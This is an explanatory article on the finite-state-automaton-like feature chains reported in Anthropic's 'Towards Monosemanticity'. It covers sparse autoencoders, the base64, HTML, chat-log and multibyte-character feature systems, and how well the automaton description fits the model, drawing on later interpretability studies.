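# Finite-state automata formed by features in Anthropic's "Towards Monosemanticity"

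## The one-layer model, its features and the idea of a finite-state automaton

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023) that some internal features of a very small language model activate one another in fixed patterns as the model writes. One feature makes certain tokens likely, and those tokens, once in the text, activate the next feature. The researchers likened these groups of features to finite-state automata, which are among the simplest machines in computer science, and described groups that produce base64 strings (binary data written in 64 ordinary characters), variable names and HTML.

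### The model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is the unit of text the model reads or writes in one step, such as a word, part of a word, a symbol or sometimes a single byte. To generate text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. Each run is called a forward pass, and the only new input to the next pass is the token just added.

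The model is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, with only one layer. It represents each position in the text as a vector of 128 numbers. An attention block adds information from earlier positions to this vector. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block then multiplies the vector by a matrix to get 512 numbers and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The 512 results are the activations of the block's neurons. Another matrix converts them back to 128 numbers, and a final matrix, the unembedding, produces a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

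Bricken and colleagues trained the model on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection that includes a lot of scientific writing, computer code and chat logs. They used far more text than such a small network needs because they guessed that long training would give cleaner internal representations. The model still writes very poorly. They studied it because it was about the simplest language model that nobody understood. Members of the same group had earlier worked out how one-layer models with only attention behave, but their method fails when the model has an MLP block.

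### Why single neurons are hard to read

Studying the MLP block one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. One neuron in the model, for example, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

A possible cause is superposition. A text can have many properties that help to predict the next token (it is in Korean, it is a citation, it is inside an HTML tag), surely more than 512, but only a few hold at any one position. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network represents each property as a pattern spread over many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many patterns. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so if there are more patterns than that, some must overlap, and an active pattern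 slightly activates the patterns it overlaps. When few patterns are active at once, this interference is small enough for the network to distinguish them.

A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition, as a small calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows. In their example, a network has a single neuron that is either on or off, and the data has four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. Training minimises the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. If the neuron is on only for A, the network can give A's token a probability of 1, but it has to split the probability evenly among three tokens in the other situations, for a loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always splits the probability between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or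 about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. The team had tried to build models without superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at a time, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. They then concentrated on decomposing the activations of an ordinary model after training.

### Features and the sparse autoencoder

A feature, in this sense, is a direction in the space of neuron activations that is active on a particular kind of text. The decomposition rests on the idea that a handful of features, added together, can approximate the activations at any token:

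x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the vector of 512 neuron activations at one token, and b is a vector that is the same for every token. The vector dᵢ is the direction of feature i; it has 512 entries and length one. The number fᵢ(x), which is zero or positive, measures how active feature i is at that token.

Suppose there are 4,096 features. Finding their activations from 512 numbers then looks hopeless, since there are eight times as many unknowns as equations. What rescues the problem is sparsity: nearly all the fᵢ are zero. Even so, the exact version is computationally very hard, and Bricken and colleagues settled for a small network that makes a good guess in one step. This is the sparse autoencoder. Its encoder computes

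fᵢ(x) = ReLU( Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ )ᵢ

where Wₑ is a matrix with one row per feature, b_d is the same constant vector as b above, and bₑ holds one adjustable offset per feature. Feature i is active when x − b_d lines up with row i of the matrix well enough to push the sum above zero. The decoder then multiplies each activation by its direction dᵢ, adds everything up together with b_d, and so arrives at a reconstruction, x̂. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise

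L = average over x of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁ ]

The squared error ‖x − x̂‖² penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The other part of the loss, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the feature activations multiplied by a constant λ that the researchers choose. It favours reconstructions that use few features. Each dᵢ must have length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match, without making the activations any sparser.

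Bricken and colleagues trained each sparse autoencoder on about 8 billion activation vectors. They chose this simple method partly because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot use. A sparse autoencoder has much the same form as an MLP block and presumably much the same power.

The full set of features from one run is called a dictionary. The label A/0/45 means feature 45 in dictionary 0 for transformer A. Transformer B differs from A only in its random starting point. Dictionary A/0 has 512 features, A/1 has 4,096 and A/2 has 16,384, and the sizes go up to 131,072 in A/5. Features in larger dictionaries are more specific. For example, A/0 has one base64 feature, A/0/45, while A/1 has three. Nearly all the automaton-like systems come from A/0, which has as many features as the model has neurons.

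There is fairly good evidence that the features in A/1, the dictionary the researchers examined most closely, improve on neurons. A blinded annotator scored samples of features and neurons for interpretability out of 14. The median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the annotator could not form a hypothesis about it. The annotator was one of the paper's authors and the sample was small (162 features and neurons in all), but the gap is very wide. Features also recur across models. The median correlation between a feature in A/1 and its closest match in transformer B was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons, so the features are not just accidents of one training run.

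It is harder to judge how much of the MLP block's effect the features capture. When the researchers replaced the neuron activations with the A/1 reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in loss that the MLP block provides. With A/5, it kept 94.5%. The researchers advise treating these figures with considerable caution because a model with its MLP block switched off, the baseline for the comparison, is easy to beat.

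Opinion on sparse autoencoders is more divided now than it was in 2023. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that these autoencoders perform worse than simple baselines at detecting or steering a concept chosen in advance, but are powerful for discovering concepts that nobody had specified. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still describes sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool for studying safety-relevant behaviour. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, add that a feature can be interpretable or useful without faithfully describing what the model computes.

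### From features to next tokens

The training of the autoencoder uses neuron activations and nothing that comes after them. What a feature does to the model's output is therefore a separate question, and its answer serves as an independent check on the feature. In a model with one layer the question is also unusually easy. After the neuron activations there remain only matrix multiplications and one normalisation step, and Bricken and colleagues collapse these into a single product:

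vᵢ = dᵢ · W_down · π · L · W_unembed

The direction dᵢ is multiplied by the matrix W_down, which maps its 512 numbers back to 128. In place of the normalisation step, π subtracts the mean and L (not the loss here) rescales each entry by a fixed amount. W_unembed then gives the feature's logit weights, one for each token in the vocabulary. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the researchers can shift the weights to make their median zero. A positive weight then means that the feature raises the token's logit relative to the median.

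An active feature raises the logit of token k by roughly its activation times its logit weight for k. For example, an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.4 (invented numbers) add 2 to the logit, which multiplies the odds of that token relative to a token with weight zero by e², or about 7.4. This is approximate because the true normalisation depends on everything else that is active at the same position, which L ignores. The approximation would be much worse in a deeper model, since later layers could transform or cancel the feature's contribution.

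Logit weights can also be misleading if they are too small to matter, or if a feature is active only where other parts of the model have already ruled out the tokens it favours. So Bricken and colleagues also intervened on the features. They subtracted a feature from the activations and recorded which predictions got worse, and in other trials they held a feature at a high value and generated text with the model.

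The feature for Arabic script, A/1/3450, illustrates how a feature's activations relate to its effect on the model's predictions. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active, and 98% of those where its activation exceeds 5. Most of its logit weights are near zero, but a small, separate group of tokens has much larger positive weights, and these are mostly Arabic characters and the bytes that encode them. Subtracting the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, as expected. The researchers acknowledge that they picked this feature, along with a few others, because it was easy to test.

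Each feature in this model is therefore both a detector, active on a certain kind of text, and an action, raising the probability of certain tokens. Sometimes the action explains what the feature detects. A/0/341 is most active on the word "the" in mathematical writing, which makes it a token-in-context feature, meaning that it is active on one token, mainly in one kind of text. But it is also active on words like "special" and "this". Its logit weights favour words such as "denominator", so it is better described as predicting the rest of a mathematical noun phrase, since "special" and "this" come before such phrases too.

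### Finite-state automata

A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine that is always in one of a finite number of states. It reads symbols one at a time, and the current state and symbol determine the next state. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, define it by five items: an alphabet Σ of symbols, a finite set Q of states, a set I of possible starting states, a set F of possible final states, and a set δ of transitions. A transition is a triple (q, a, q′), meaning that symbol a takes the machine from state q to state q′. The automaton is deterministic if it has one starting state, never moves without reading a symbol, and has at most one transition for each pair of state and symbol.

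A subway turnstile is a simple example of a finite-state automaton. It has two states, locked and unlocked, and two input symbols, "coin" and "push". A coin unlocks the turnstile, and a push lets the passenger through and locks it again. Pushing a locked turnstile or putting a coin in an unlocked one leaves its state unchanged.

A probabilistic automaton attaches a probability to every transition, and so can generate sequences as well as read them. Each state also has a probability of stopping there, and for every state the outgoing transitions and the stopping probability must sum to 1. With invented figures for a quiet station, the turnstile becomes:

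| Present state | Event | Next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | coin | Unlocked | 0.7 |
| Locked | push | Locked | 0.1 |
| Locked | stop | none | 0.2 |
| Unlocked | push | Locked | 0.9 |
| Unlocked | coin | Unlocked | 0.1 |

If the turnstile always starts locked, the sequence "coin, push" and then nothing more has probability 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.126. In a non-deterministic automaton, several paths can produce the same sequence, and the sequence's probability is the sum of those paths' probabilities.

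The key property of such a machine is that the probabilities of the next event, and hence of the next state, depend only on the present state. The turnstile is locked after both "coin, push" and "coin, coin, push", so the odds of what happens next are the same. An automaton can retain more information about the past only by having more states. An n-gram model, for instance, predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, so it needs a separate state for every possible run of n − 1 words, and the number of states grows exponentially with n. Cotterell and colleagues call a language model finite-state if some automaton with weighted transitions assigns every string the same probability as the model does. This is a demanding standard because the match must hold even for atypical strings.

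## How features chain through written tokens, from base64 to HTML

### One cycle

Suppose the model is partway through a base64 string. The feature A/0/45 is active on the last token and raises the logits of tokens such as "Qg" and "zA". The program running the model picks one of these, say "Qg", and adds it to the text. In the next forward pass, A/0/45 is active on "Qg" too, because the text still looks like base64. In other kinds of text, the new token activates a different feature, which raises the logits of different tokens. The active feature corresponds to the automaton's state, and the written token is the symbol that moves the automaton to its next state.

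One feature can affect the next only through the written token. In a one-layer model, attention comes before the MLP block, so attention at the new position can use the earlier tokens but not the features that were active on them. Those features affect only the logits at their own positions.

The strength of the link from feature i to feature j can be written as

Sᵢⱼ = Σₖ P(token k | i active) · P(j active | token k)

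where the sum runs over every token k in the vocabulary. P(token k | i active) is the average probability that the model gives to token k as the next token when feature i is active. P(j active | token k) is the share of occurrences of token k on which feature j is active. The formula is a reconstruction: Bricken and colleagues describe the chaining in words and give no such expression.

Sᵢⱼ is a simplification, because whether feature j is active depends on the earlier text as well as on token k. An exact version would count only the occurrences of k that come just after feature i was active. The values of Sᵢⱼ for a given i also need not sum to 1, since one token usually activates several features. They work as an automaton's transition probabilities only within a small group of features where at most one is active at a time.

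The logit weights enter through P(token k | i active). On any one occasion, the probability of token k is

P(k) = exp(oₖ + a·vᵢₖ) / Σₘ exp(oₘ + a·vᵢₘ)

Here a is the activation of feature i, vᵢₖ is its logit weight for token k, and oₖ is the rest of that token's logit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that base64-like tokens would have a total probability of 5% without the feature, and that the feature adds 5 to each of their logits. Their odds rise by a factor of e⁵, about 148, and their total probability rises to 89%.

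Bricken and colleagues have evidence for each half of the link separately. But in some trials they held a feature at a high value, which keeps it active whatever the model writes, so we can't tell from the resulting text whether the new tokens would have reactivated the feature on their own.

### Base64

The smallest reported system is a single feature, A/0/45, that keeps reactivating itself. It is active on all tokens of base64 strings and raises the probability of tokens that could plausibly continue them. Joshua Batson, a co-author of the paper, explained the feature in a thread posted as thebasepoint (2023). He listed "zc", "Ct" and "ZY" among the tokens it makes more likely and compared base64 strings to the jumbled codes in links to online videos.

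One feature is enough for base64 because the text looks nearly random. The current token reveals little about the next, so the model can do little better than raise the probability of every token that might occur in base64. Some tokens need a smaller increase than others. "Qg" is rare outside base64, but "fr" is also an abbreviation for French and may already be fairly likely. Bricken and colleagues use this to explain why the logit weights of A/1/2357, the main base64 feature after the split into three in A/1, shade gradually from base64 tokens into ordinary ones, without the clear gap in the Arabic feature's weights.

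If the feature in a loop like this reactivates itself with probability s at each step, a run lasts 1/(1 − s) tokens on average, counting the first. With the invented figures above, and assuming that base64-like tokens always activate the feature and others never do, s is 0.89 and the average run is about 9 tokens. If the feature added 7 to the logits instead of 5, s would be 0.98 and the average run about 59 tokens. A fairly small change in the feature's activation therefore makes a large difference to how long the model keeps writing base64.

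### Capitals and underscores

Programmers often write the names of constants in capitals, with underscores between the words, as in ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. Two features in A/0 together produce such names. A/0/207 is active on the text in capitals and A/0/358 on the underscores. A word in capitals makes an underscore likely, and the underscore makes another word in capitals likely, so the two features alternate until the name ends. Two tokens in capitals can also come in a row, because the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, breaks long or rare words into pieces.

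With invented probabilities, the system looks like this:

| Active feature | Next token | Next active feature | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/0/207 (capitals) | underscore | A/0/358 | 0.5 |
| A/0/207 (capitals) | more capitals | A/0/207 | 0.3 |
| A/0/207 (capitals) | anything else | none (exit) | 0.2 |
| A/0/358 (underscore) | capitals | A/0/207 | 0.9 |
| A/0/358 (underscore) | anything else | none (exit) | 0.1 |

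Each probability in the table is a value of Sᵢⱼ, except for the exits, which are the remaining probability. For example, if the model gives the underscore a probability of 0.5 after capitals, and an underscore there always activates A/0/358, the link from A/0/207 to A/0/358 is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

A name that starts with a capitals token is 6 tokens long on average. Let c be the expected number of capitals tokens and u the expected number of underscores. An underscore follows half of the capitals tokens, so u = 0.5c. The capitals tokens are the first one, those that follow other capitals tokens and those that follow underscores, so c = 1 + 0.3c + 0.9u. Substituting for u gives c = 1 + 0.75c, so c is 4 and u is 2.

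The table also gives the probability of a particular pattern of capitals and underscores, such as that of ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. If ARRAY, MAX and VALUE are one token each, a run that has begun with a capitals token follows this pattern with probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 4%. The table doesn't give the probability of the specific words, because it groups individual tokens together.

### Characters split into two tokens

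Bricken and colleagues report that two-feature systems are quite common in languages whose characters the tokenizer sometimes splits in two. If a character is too rare in the training text to have its own token, the tokenizer represents it by tokens for pieces of its byte sequence. Unicode gives every character a number, and the UTF-8 encoding stores that number in one to four bytes, using one for an English letter and three for a Tamil character.

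The Tamil letter ண, for instance, has the bytes `\xe0\xae\xa3`, which the tokenizer splits into `\xe0\xae` and `\xa3`. The prefix, `\xe0\xae`, roughly gives the character's Unicode block, and the suffix, `\xa3`, identifies the character within that block. Tamil needs only two prefixes, `\xe0\xae` and `\xe0\xaf`, because Unicode reserves 128 places for Tamil and the last byte of a three-byte character can take 64 values. One feature is active on the prefixes and makes suffixes more likely, another is active on the suffixes and makes prefixes more likely, and the model alternates between them as it writes.

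The larger dictionary A/1 also has features for different parts of a character in other scripts. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic character, A/1/3399 is active on the first token, and the Arabic feature A/1/3450 is typically active only on the last. Most Hebrew characters begin with the byte `\xd7`. A/1/1016 is active on that byte and raises the predicted probability of the bytes that can complete a Hebrew character.

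Chinese is more complicated, because many common characters have their own tokens while the tokenizer splits many others. The characters also span several large Unicode blocks. The main block alone has 20,992 code points, which at 64 per prefix makes 328 prefixes, compared with two for Tamil. Bricken and colleagues found two features that together cover whole characters, prefixes and suffixes. One is active on prefixes and makes a suffix more likely to come next. The other is active on both whole characters and suffixes, and makes either a whole character or a new prefix more likely.

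Whole characters and suffixes can share a feature because the same tokens can follow both. A suffix completes a character, so the text is then at the same point as if the model had written the whole character in one token. Only a prefix leaves a character unfinished. Computer scientists simplify automata in the same way, merging two states when exactly the same continuations are possible from both. The shared feature can follow itself, as it does through any run of common characters, whereas in the Tamil system every character takes the model through both features.

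### HTML

HTML, the language of web pages, puts its instructions in angle brackets. The tag `<div>` opens a section of a page, for example, and `<span>` marks a stretch of text within a line. A/0 has four features that follow one another around a typical piece of HTML. Bricken and colleagues give `<div>\n\t\t<span>` as the sort of text that the system might generate, where `\n` is a line break and `\t` a tab. Treating the line break and the two tabs as one token, the steps are:

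| Last token | Active feature | What the feature favours | Token written next |
|---|---|---|---|
| `<` | A/0/20 | tag names | `div` |
| `div` | A/0/0 | the end of a tag | `>` |
| `>` | A/0/30 | whitespace | `\n\t\t` |
| `\n\t\t` | A/0/494 | the start of a new tag | `<` |
| `<` | A/0/20 | tag names | `span` |
| `span` | A/0/0 | the end of a tag | `>` |

After four tokens, the model returns to A/0/20 and the cycle repeats. The tag name is different the second time, but the features are the same. None of these four features represents which tags are still open, so the cycle alone cannot match closing tags to opening ones.

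Bricken and colleagues call this cycle the main path and point out a notable gap in it, which is that a tag name does not always lead straight to `>`. A link, for instance, begins with `<a href="`, followed by an address and a closing quotation mark. When A/0/0 is active, the model may write "href", which puts the text in a more complex state that the A/0 features do not describe. Bricken and colleagues add that the system would be much more complex in A/1.

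### Chat logs

Angle brackets also appear in logs of Internet Relay Chat (IRC), an old form of plain-text group chat, where they enclose the writer's nickname before each message. Bricken and colleagues found four features that form a separate system for such logs. They give `<nickonia_> lol ubuntu ;)` as an example of what this system might produce. Ubuntu is a version of the Linux operating system.

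The character `<` should be followed by a tag name in HTML and by a nickname in a chat log. The features that become active after it therefore depend on the earlier text as well as the token, and attention carries information from that text to the new position. For tokens like `<`, P(j active | token k) in the link formula is an average over very different contexts.

*Towards Monosemanticity* presumed that the model's training data, the Pile, contains a lot of chat about Linux. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) confirms that one of the dataset's 22 parts consists of public logs from the Ubuntu channels of Freenode, an IRC network. These logs make up only 0.88% of the data by size, but that is still roughly 900 million of the model's 100 billion training tokens, if their share of tokens matches their share of bytes. The logs also all have much the same format. Arabic script is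 even rarer in the data, and the model developed several features for it.

The model probably learned much of its HTML from GitHub, the code-sharing site that supplies 7.59% of the Pile. The Pile's largest source is a collection of web pages, but Gao and colleagues ran these through a program that extracts the text, which would have removed most of the tags.

### A memorised licence phrase

Open-source programs often carry a notice that denies any warranty of "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE". In the large dictionary A/4, Bricken and colleagues found a sequence of features that in effect memorises part of this phrase. Each feature is active at one point in the phrase and makes the next token more likely. Unlike the loops for base64 or HTML, this sequence ends, and it allows almost no variation in wording.

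The phrase was common in the training data. The GNU General Public License, one of the best-known open-source licences, recommends putting a notice that contains it at the top of every source file. A Linux commit titled *treewide* shows the notice in one such file, where a one-line label replaces it. The sizes that Gao and colleagues report imply that the GitHub part of the Pile has about 19 million documents, so even if only one in a hundred had the notice, there would be 190,000 copies.

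Features like these appear only in relatively large dictionaries. The features in a small dictionary mostly cover text that is common enough to matter for the reconstruction, and one stock phrase contributes very little to the average error. A/2, which is between A/0 and A/4 in size, already has a chain with a single link, in which the feature A/2/12310 makes "19" more likely after "COVID-".

Bricken and colleagues connect the licence phrase to an earlier theory of memorisation from the same group. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) asked how a network could store text word for word. Reserving one neuron for each sequence would be very wasteful. Superposition lets memorised sequences share neurons without their patterns interfering, because two of them never occur at the same position.

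Henighan and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress lists of 10,000 numbers, nearly all of them zero, into two numbers and then reconstruct the lists. When the training set was small, the network represented each example separately and spaced the examples evenly around a circle. With a large training set, it represented five of the 10,000 underlying properties and largely ignored the rest. The researchers call the first kind of representation "data point features" and the second "generalizing features", and suggest that a network memorises when it uses data point features.

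The licence features fit this description fairly well, since they are nearly either on or off and respond to one very specific situation. The experiment is a looser match, because the language model was trained on an enormous amount of varied text in which a few phrases recurred. A follow-up by Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, is closer to that situation and was published alongside the original results. He trained the same kind of network on 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times. The network learned four generalising features and a fifth that represented the repeated example. A network can therefore memorise a repeated item while generalising about everything else, at least when it has only two numbers with which to represent each example.

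Henighan and colleagues call their theory naive and expect it to be too simple. Bricken and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find features as narrow as the licence ones in a model with 512 neurons, and think mechanisms so deep in superposition are probably very noisy.

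## How well the automaton description fits

Bricken and colleagues tested many single features carefully, but they did not do the same for feature assemblies, which are groups of features that activate one another through the tokens the model writes. Most of their tests used the A/1 dictionary, while nearly all the assemblies come from A/0.

### Tests of single features

Ablation subtracts a feature from the activations. In a one-layer model, removing a feature at one position can't affect the predictions at other positions, so ablation shows what the feature does at each step. Without the Arabic feature A/1/3450, the model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens but, in one sample text, better at predicting the full stop. In pinned sampling, the researchers held the same feature at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of the numbers from 1 to 10. The model wrote text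 that matched their interpretation of the feature.

The correlations between the two models' features also concern A/1. Their median is 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They measure whether two features are active on the same tokens, but the features' logit weights agree less well. The two models' Arabic features have a correlation of 0.91 in activation but only 0.23 in logit weights. Most of those weights are small and look like noise, but the large ones, which are for Arabic tokens, agree.

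Features might also reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned. To check this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in the transformer and trained an autoencoder on the scrambled model. Many of the resulting features were active on a single token, such as "span" or "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the others. They had Claude write an explanation of each feature and use it to predict where the feature would be active. The scrambled model's features had a higher median score than those in A/1, because single-token features are easy to predict. Claude also used the explanations to judge which tokens each feature makes more likely. Median accuracy on this task was 74% for A/1, 53% for neurons and 50% for the scrambled model, which is no better than guessing.

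A link between features has two steps. A feature makes certain next tokens more likely, and the token that is written then activates another feature. The second step needs no learning, since even a scrambled model can easily have one feature for `<` and another for `>`. Predicting sensible next tokens from a feature does need learning, and A/1 is clearly better at it than the scrambled model.

Later controls give more reason for caution. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared trained and randomised versions of Pythia, a family of public language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Automated scores for the features' activations were often similar for both versions, although the gap was wider in small models. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*,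 instead fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, or kept them close to random, while training the rest. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing a model's behaviour through its features, they scored 0.73, against 0.72 for fully trained ones.

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder they tried found only 7–9% of these features, nearly all of them common ones, but accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data. A feature can therefore do well on the usual tests without being a unit that the model uses. If the features in an automaton are not such units, another dictionary might divide the same behaviour into different states.

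### Evidence about the assemblies

"Towards Monosemanticity" gives no measured transition rates for any assembly, such as how often A/0/0 (tag names) follows A/0/20 (`<`), or how often the model leaves the HTML cycle. It shows diagrams of the features and, for some assemblies, an example of text the assembly might produce. Readers can look up the A/0 features in an online browser and check by eye what each one responds to and predicts.

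Pinned sampling can't fill this gap, because the feature stays active whatever the model writes. In the earlier invented example, the active base64 feature gives base64-like tokens a total probability of 89%. If only a fifth of those tokens activated the feature again, then without pinning it would reactivate itself with probability 0.89 × 0.2, or about 0.18, and a run would last 1.2 tokens on average. With the feature pinned, the model would write base64-like tokens at 89% of steps throughout the trial.

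A better test would be to activate the feature at a single position, let the model write one token, and check whether the feature is active on that token without further intervention. Repeating the trial without the initial activation would show how much of the effect is due to the feature. For a system of two features, the researcher would activate one and measure the other. Letting the model continue writing would also show how many tokens in a row the feature stays active. If the feature reactivates itself with the same probability at every step, a run that has lasted twenty tokens should be as likely to end at the next token as one that has lasted two.

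The result of such a trial would depend on the surrounding text. The DNA feature A/1/2937, for example, is sometimes inactive on the first few tokens of a DNA sequence, so artificially activating it in the middle of ordinary prose might fail to start the loop even if the loop is stable in a long sequence. It would also be sensible to remove the feature for one step inside a real sequence and see whether the model then writes something else.

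### Comparison with the definition

An automaton is in exactly one state at a time, whereas several features can be active on the same token. Each combination of active features could be treated as a state, but 512 features that are either on or off have 2⁵¹² combinations, or about 10¹⁵⁴. These states would still ignore how strongly each feature is active. When A/1/3450 is barely active, only 25% of the tokens are Arabic, compared with 98% when its activation is above 5. A stronger activation also changes the logits more, so the same feature can lead to different next-token probabilities. An automaton could reproduce this only with separate states for different strengths.

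A more basic difference is that an automaton's current state fixes the probabilities of everything that follows, while the transformer's next active feature depends on the new token and on whatever attention collects from the earlier text. By the end of a long DNA sequence, A/1/2937 is the only active feature, although it may have been inactive at the start. The same token can therefore have different effects early and late in the sequence.

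A model that reads at most a fixed number of tokens is technically finite-state, since each text it can read could count as a state. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens, that would take about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ states. The automaton description is useful only if a few features predict the next step nearly as well as the whole text does.

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, studied a public autoencoder for GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. They estimated that 35–45% of the autoencoder's features mainly reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. This gives some reason to think that the last token or two also nearly determine which A/0 feature is active. If so, an automaton will fit well, but it will reveal less about the model, because a table of which tokens usually follow which would contain much of the same information.

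#### Nested tags

No finite automaton can fully capture HTML, because tags can nest to any depth. A `<div>` section can contain another `<div>` section, and each opening tag needs its own closing tag. An automaton with 10 states could be given 11 texts, one for each number of opening `<div>` tags from 0 to 10. At least two of the texts must leave it in the same state. If those are the texts with three and seven tags, the automaton allows the same continuations for both, although one needs three closing tags and the other needs seven. A larger automaton fails in the same way at deeper nesting.

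A finite automaton can track tags nested to a maximum depth d, but its state must record every open tag in order. With t tag names, this takes 1 + t + t² + … + tᵈ states, which is 111,111 for ten names and a depth of five.

This objection is weaker against the automaton as a description of the model, because the model probably can't match deeply nested tags either. In *Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) trained one-layer transformers on strings of symbols that balance like opening and closing brackets. These strings were 32 symbols long, with at most two levels of nesting. On average, the transformers accepted 86% of correct strings about 100 symbols long and 59% of those about 1,000 symbols long.

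### The number of states

The number of states in an assembly depends on the size of the dictionary. The three base64 features in A/1 together cover roughly the same tokens as the single feature A/0/45. A/1/2357 is mostly active on letters and A/1/2364 on digits, while A/1/1544 responds to base64 strings that encode ASCII text. Its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces, suggested this interpretation. A/2 has many more base64 features.

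The letter and digit features predict nearly the same tokens, except that the digit feature gives much less weight to digits. Bricken and colleagues trace this to the tokenizer, which joins two adjacent digits into one token. For example, it splits "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp". Another digit therefore can't follow a single-digit token, even in a random string. This rule appears in the larger system in A/1 but not in the one-state system in A/0.

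Bricken and colleagues don't think this makes the smaller dictionary wrong. They conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would find an ideal set of features, and that a small one finds broader features that describe about the same behaviour. A/0 would then summarise the larger dictionaries, and the exact number of features would matter less than it seems. They suggest using a small dictionary to find the main categories of behaviour and a larger one to study the details.

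The theory of Markov chains gives an exact condition for when such a summary works. A Markov chain is a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Suppose we sort its states into groups and treat each group as a single state. The result is a Markov chain for every choice of starting probabilities only if

Σ_{m in B} p(n, m) = Σ_{m in B} p(n′, m)

for every group B and any two states n and n′ that belong to the same group. Here p(n, m) is the probability of moving from n to m. In words, all the states in a group must have the same total probability of moving into any given group. A chain that meets this condition is called lumpable.

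Here is an invented chain for the three base64 features:

| Present feature | Letters next | Digits next | Encoded text next | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Digits | 0.82 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Encoded text | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

All three features have an exit probability of 0.10, so we can merge them into one base64 state that continues with probability 0.90. The rule about digits doesn't affect how long the string lasts. But suppose the encoded-text feature had an exit probability of only 0.02. The merged state's exit probability would then depend on which of the three features was active, and a string that had already lasted a long time would be more likely to continue.

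"Towards Monosemanticity" does not report the transition rates needed to check this condition. The way features split also complicates the idea of a summary. Merging states requires each small state to belong to exactly one group, but the mathematics and physics features traced from A/0 to larger dictionaries both split and merge. One feature in a larger dictionary can therefore descend from several in A/0.

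### Experiments with known machines

Other researchers have trained transformers on sequences from machines they designed, so that they knew the true states. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) used a machine with 100 states, each leading to 10 others with equal probability. They wrote each state as two digits, so the sequence 18, 00, 39 became the tokens 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. They trained a four-layer transformer whose activations passed through codebooks, which are learned lists of vectors called codes. In the version they analysed, each codebook replaced an activation with the single most similar code.

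In Tamkin and colleagues' codebook transformer, individual codes came to represent individual states, with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best matching neurons. When they replaced the active codes in the MLP layers with those of another state, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to that state's successors. This resembles the single intervention that the Anthropic assemblies lack. However, the codebooks forced the model to use discrete states, which reduced the share of valid transitions it generated to 63.65%, compared with 96.77% for the same kind of transformer without codebooks.

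Adriaensen and Maene left the transformer's activations continuous. They cited Anthropic's automaton-like features as a sign that state machines matter for models of real language. They tried to extract Moore machines from one-layer transformers; a Moore machine is an automaton that gives an output in each state. Their algorithm builds a candidate machine, searches for strings on which the machine and the transformer give different outputs, and revises the machine. They trained 27 transformers to track the states of nine simple machines, and recovered the exact machine from 24 of the transformers.

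The transformers did not always follow the machines extracted from them, even when those machines were correct. In one task the state depended only on the first symbol of the string. The transformers and the extracted machines agreed perfectly on strings of about 100 symbols, but the agreement score fell to 0.525 at about 1,000. Attention spreads over all the symbols, so the influence of any single one shrinks as the string grows. Adriaensen and Maene suggest that one-layer transformers can learn a machine if a limited number of symbols determines its state, though even then they may fail on very long strings. The HTML cycle probably nearly meets this condition, since the last token usually shows which step comes next.

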